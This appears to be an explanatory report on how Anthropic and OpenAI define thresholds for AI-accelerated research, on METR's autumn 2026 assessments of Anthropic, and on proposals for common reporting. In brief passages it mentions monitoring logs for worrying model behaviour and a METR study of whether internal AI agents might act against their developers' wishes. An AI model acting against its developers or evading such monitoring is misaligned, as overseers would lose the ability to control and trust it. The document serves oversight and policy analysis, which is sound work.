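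The policy doesn't specify how to measure "aggregate capabilities". Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but another set of benchmarks could give a different rate.

The July version of Anthropic's definition also leaves the comparison period unspecified, whereas the February version referred to progress between 2018 and 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). The choice of period could matter a great deal, because growth on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled around April 2024. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, a pace of 1.9 times the 2024–25 rate would be more than three times the earlier rate.

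The words "plausible" and "substantial" leave room for judgement about the cause. For example, two people could agree that AI accounts for 40% of a speed-up but disagree about whether that share is substantial.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a clearer comparison date, 2024. Its "High" threshold for self-improvement is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Its "Critical" threshold is either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or several months of producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

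OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, but doesn't define how large a generation is on any index. It also doesn't specify how to measure the help an assistant gives. In METR's survey, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce at most twice as much value, and OpenAI's framework has no rule for choosing between such figures.

The two companies also set very different thresholds for how much AI must speed up progress. If AI made a company improve its models three times as fast as before, the company would probably have passed Anthropic's threshold but would be well short of OpenAI's, which is five times. Saying that a developer has "crossed the threshold for AI research" therefore means little without naming the policy.

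### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and METR published several judgements that seem to contradict each other. The table's figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from thezvi, and the quotations from Anthropic come from Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The judgement about July comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

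| Date | Document | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | a speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 5 November | METR's assessment of Anthropic | roughly double the earlier pace, mostly because of AI |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | "plausible" that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold |
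| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | second amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus | threshold met |

Cotra read METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this decision on its overall pace and on the models it expected to build, not on anything its current models had already shown.

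Some of the disagreement came from the data. Estimates rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 as Anthropic and METR included newer models, several of them unreleased. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. With a range that wide, the data alone can't show whether the pace has doubled.

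There was less disagreement about how much AI contributed to the speed-up of 2025. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused it, but considered AI a key reason why the faster trend continued. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted so long. The policy requires only that a large contribution from AI be plausible.

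Much of the rest depends on the wording of the comparison. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is almost double Anthropic's old pace but, by the earlier calculation, only about 1.6 times the pace Anthropic could have reached by now without AI.

The policy requires a doubling by both comparisons. If AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled it:

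2.7 / (1 + 0.2 × 1.7) ≈ 2.0

Cotra's reading therefore works best if "the rate we'd expect" means a continuation of the old trend. On the stricter reading of that phrase, METR's central estimate is too low, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 3, which would be high enough.

This calculation matters less because the threshold uses the word "expect", so Anthropic can meet it before any doubling has happened. Relying on expectations makes sense because benchmarks measure finished models, and by the time they show an acceleration, the research behind it is months old. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

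In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination.

### What crossing the threshold changes

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' tendencies, and better searches for ways around its safeguards. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

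Anthropic commits to delaying development in one situation. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for AI research. If a significantly redacted risk report covers a highly capable model, the policy requires a full external review. If the company's pace has crossed the threshold but no current model has, it isn't clear whether that requirement applies, although Anthropic lists external review among its plans for this threshold.

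Crossing the threshold also doesn't mean that a catastrophe is near. METR describes the threshold as an early warning, and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low even though those models might have crossed it.

### The survey about Claude Opus 4.6

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy set its threshold for AI research at the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company had ruled out this ability in earlier models partly by showing that they failed certain tests. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on those tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule it out.

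A safety test becomes less informative once models saturate it. A model that fails a test of research skills probably can't do a researcher's job, provided the testers tried hard enough to help it succeed. A model that passes might be able to do the whole job or only the kind of tasks in the test.

Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's work, and reported that they said no. It announced that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

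Such a survey is reasonable evidence against a large and obvious effect. If an AI system could do everything a junior colleague does, researchers who used it every day would probably notice. They also know about parts of the job that no benchmark includes, such as realising that an experiment has become pointless.

The survey is much weaker evidence about anything less obvious. Even if the 16 respondents were a random sample and all said no, as many as 17% of their colleagues might have said yes, at 95% confidence. A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty but wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the staff shared. For example, programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The respondents also worked for the company whose model they were judging, and a yes would have meant extra obligations for the company.

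A yes-or-no question also can't measure how close a model is to the threshold. Sixteen people could all answer no whether the model can do almost none of the job or nine-tenths of it.

METR (2026) writes that a staff survey about Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's February risk report provides little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a no. If METR had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

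METR also criticized the report for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic was in this situation by the autumn, when its staff still did the research but AI made them faster. Asking whether a model could replace a researcher would not have revealed this, because everyone could truthfully answer no while progress doubled.

### Errors in both directions

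People often overstate AI's abilities by treating a 50% horizon as the length of task a model can complete dependably. The Indian Express, in a profile of METR, describes the chart as showing the length of task an agent can complete "reliably". Claude Opus 4.5's original 50% horizon was nearly five hours, but a manager who wanted it to succeed four times out of five would have to give it tasks less than a tenth as long.

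Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) claims that AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The doubling applies only to the length of certain software tasks AI can complete, and most people's work is nothing like those tasks. Many readers took METR's 2025 paper as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that the paper contains little about AGI, apart from some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

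Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, making a model seem less capable than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its safety tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought a serious underestimate was unlikely. Still, repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance of success. If a tester who allows one attempt reports a 20% success rate on a dangerous task, an attacker who can recognise success would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

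People outside AI companies can also underestimate AI because they see only released models. This is especially serious for AI research, because a company can use a model to build its successor long before customers see it. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those already covered.

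Studies can remain influential long after the models they tested have been replaced. Sceptics used METR's finding of a 19% slowdown to argue that AI coding was mostly hype. The profile in The Indian Express adds that METR later estimated a speed-up of about 20%, but omits that METR considered the new data unreliable and the estimate probably too low. The biology trial used models from mid-2025, so it could mislead people in the same way if they cite it as evidence about current models.

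A company that underestimates its models may add safeguards too late, while one that overestimates them may waste money on safeguards or trust an agent with safety checks it can't do properly. Anthropic's use of "expect" and "plausible" makes the threshold easier to cross early. That suits an early warning, but it would be a very poor standard for deciding whether to trust AI with critical work.

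### The chart in policy and markets

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, foxphilip says that the *International AI Safety Report*, which experts from many countries write for governments, uses METR's chart as a key reference. The explainer recommends the chart as arguably the one indicator to follow for readers who have time for only one, and advises them to pay more attention to the slope than to the latest horizon. This advice is sound because the slope is more robust, but it doesn't help with decisions that depend on what a particular model can do.

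The article also shows how easily a unit can mislead. Starting from a 12-hour horizon in early 2026, it predicts that AI will complete week-long tasks in 2028, month-long ones in 2029 and year-long ones in 2031. At one doubling every seven months, these dates fit only if a week has 168 hours and a year 8,760. With working hours, the same trend gives:

| Task length | Working hours | Date on the same trend |
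|---|---|---|
| one week | 40 | early 2027 |
| one month | 167 | spring 2028 |
| one year | 2,000 | mid-2030 |

A government that used the published dates to plan would expect about a year more to prepare than the trend allows.

The Indian Express reports that Wall Street also studies the chart closely, that AI companies compete for the longest horizon, and that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. The article does not measure this effect, and investors had other reasons to buy AI shares, such as the companies' growing revenue.

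Anthropic's share prospectus offers clearer evidence that capability measurements matter to markets. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the company planned to go public in November. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened, and on 10 November it added that it had determined its threshold had been met. An investor might read that determination as a sign of better products to come, while someone worried about AI safety would read it as a warning.

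### Proposals for common reporting

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR proposed regular assessments of each AI company as a whole, which it would combine into public reports on the industry. Assessing a company instead of a model would cover unreleased systems and how staff use them.

METR has already tried part of this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR says that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies may be less willing to share evidence about how they make progress, as Anthropic's redactions in November suggest.

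Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and is working towards regular public reviews by outsiders with no financial interest in the company. Reviewers judge whether the argument is sound and whether the redactions are reasonable. For the industry, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe and whether each case is good enough. It also wants countries to use similar standards of evidence.

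The main objection is McCandlish's concern that the details would help other developers go faster. That is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker reason to withhold the size of the speed-up, which METR was able to publish.

A common report on pace could therefore leave out the methods and require every company to state:

- which index it used, and whether the data included unreleased models;
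- which earlier period it compared with;
- what share of the change it attributes to AI, with a range;
- whether its conclusion rests on results or on forecasts.

This would have made the autumn's judgements easier to compare. The August phrase "less than a factor of 2" could mean either a modest speed-up or the factor of 1.97 that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures. METR thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

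Even such a short report could reveal to competitors how strong a company's unreleased models are. Publishing it three months late would reduce that problem, but if the pace of progress has doubled, AI advances as much in those three months as it previously did in six.

The work required is a smaller objection for the largest companies. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic, and two of the company's leading experts on the subject spent substantial time helping. New tests would add to this work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, and models might saturate the tasks soon after they were ready. Anthropic suggests sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Reviewers are also scarce, and Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

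Another possibility is to give governments access to evidence withheld from the public. thezvi supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. They would need expert help to use it since, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.
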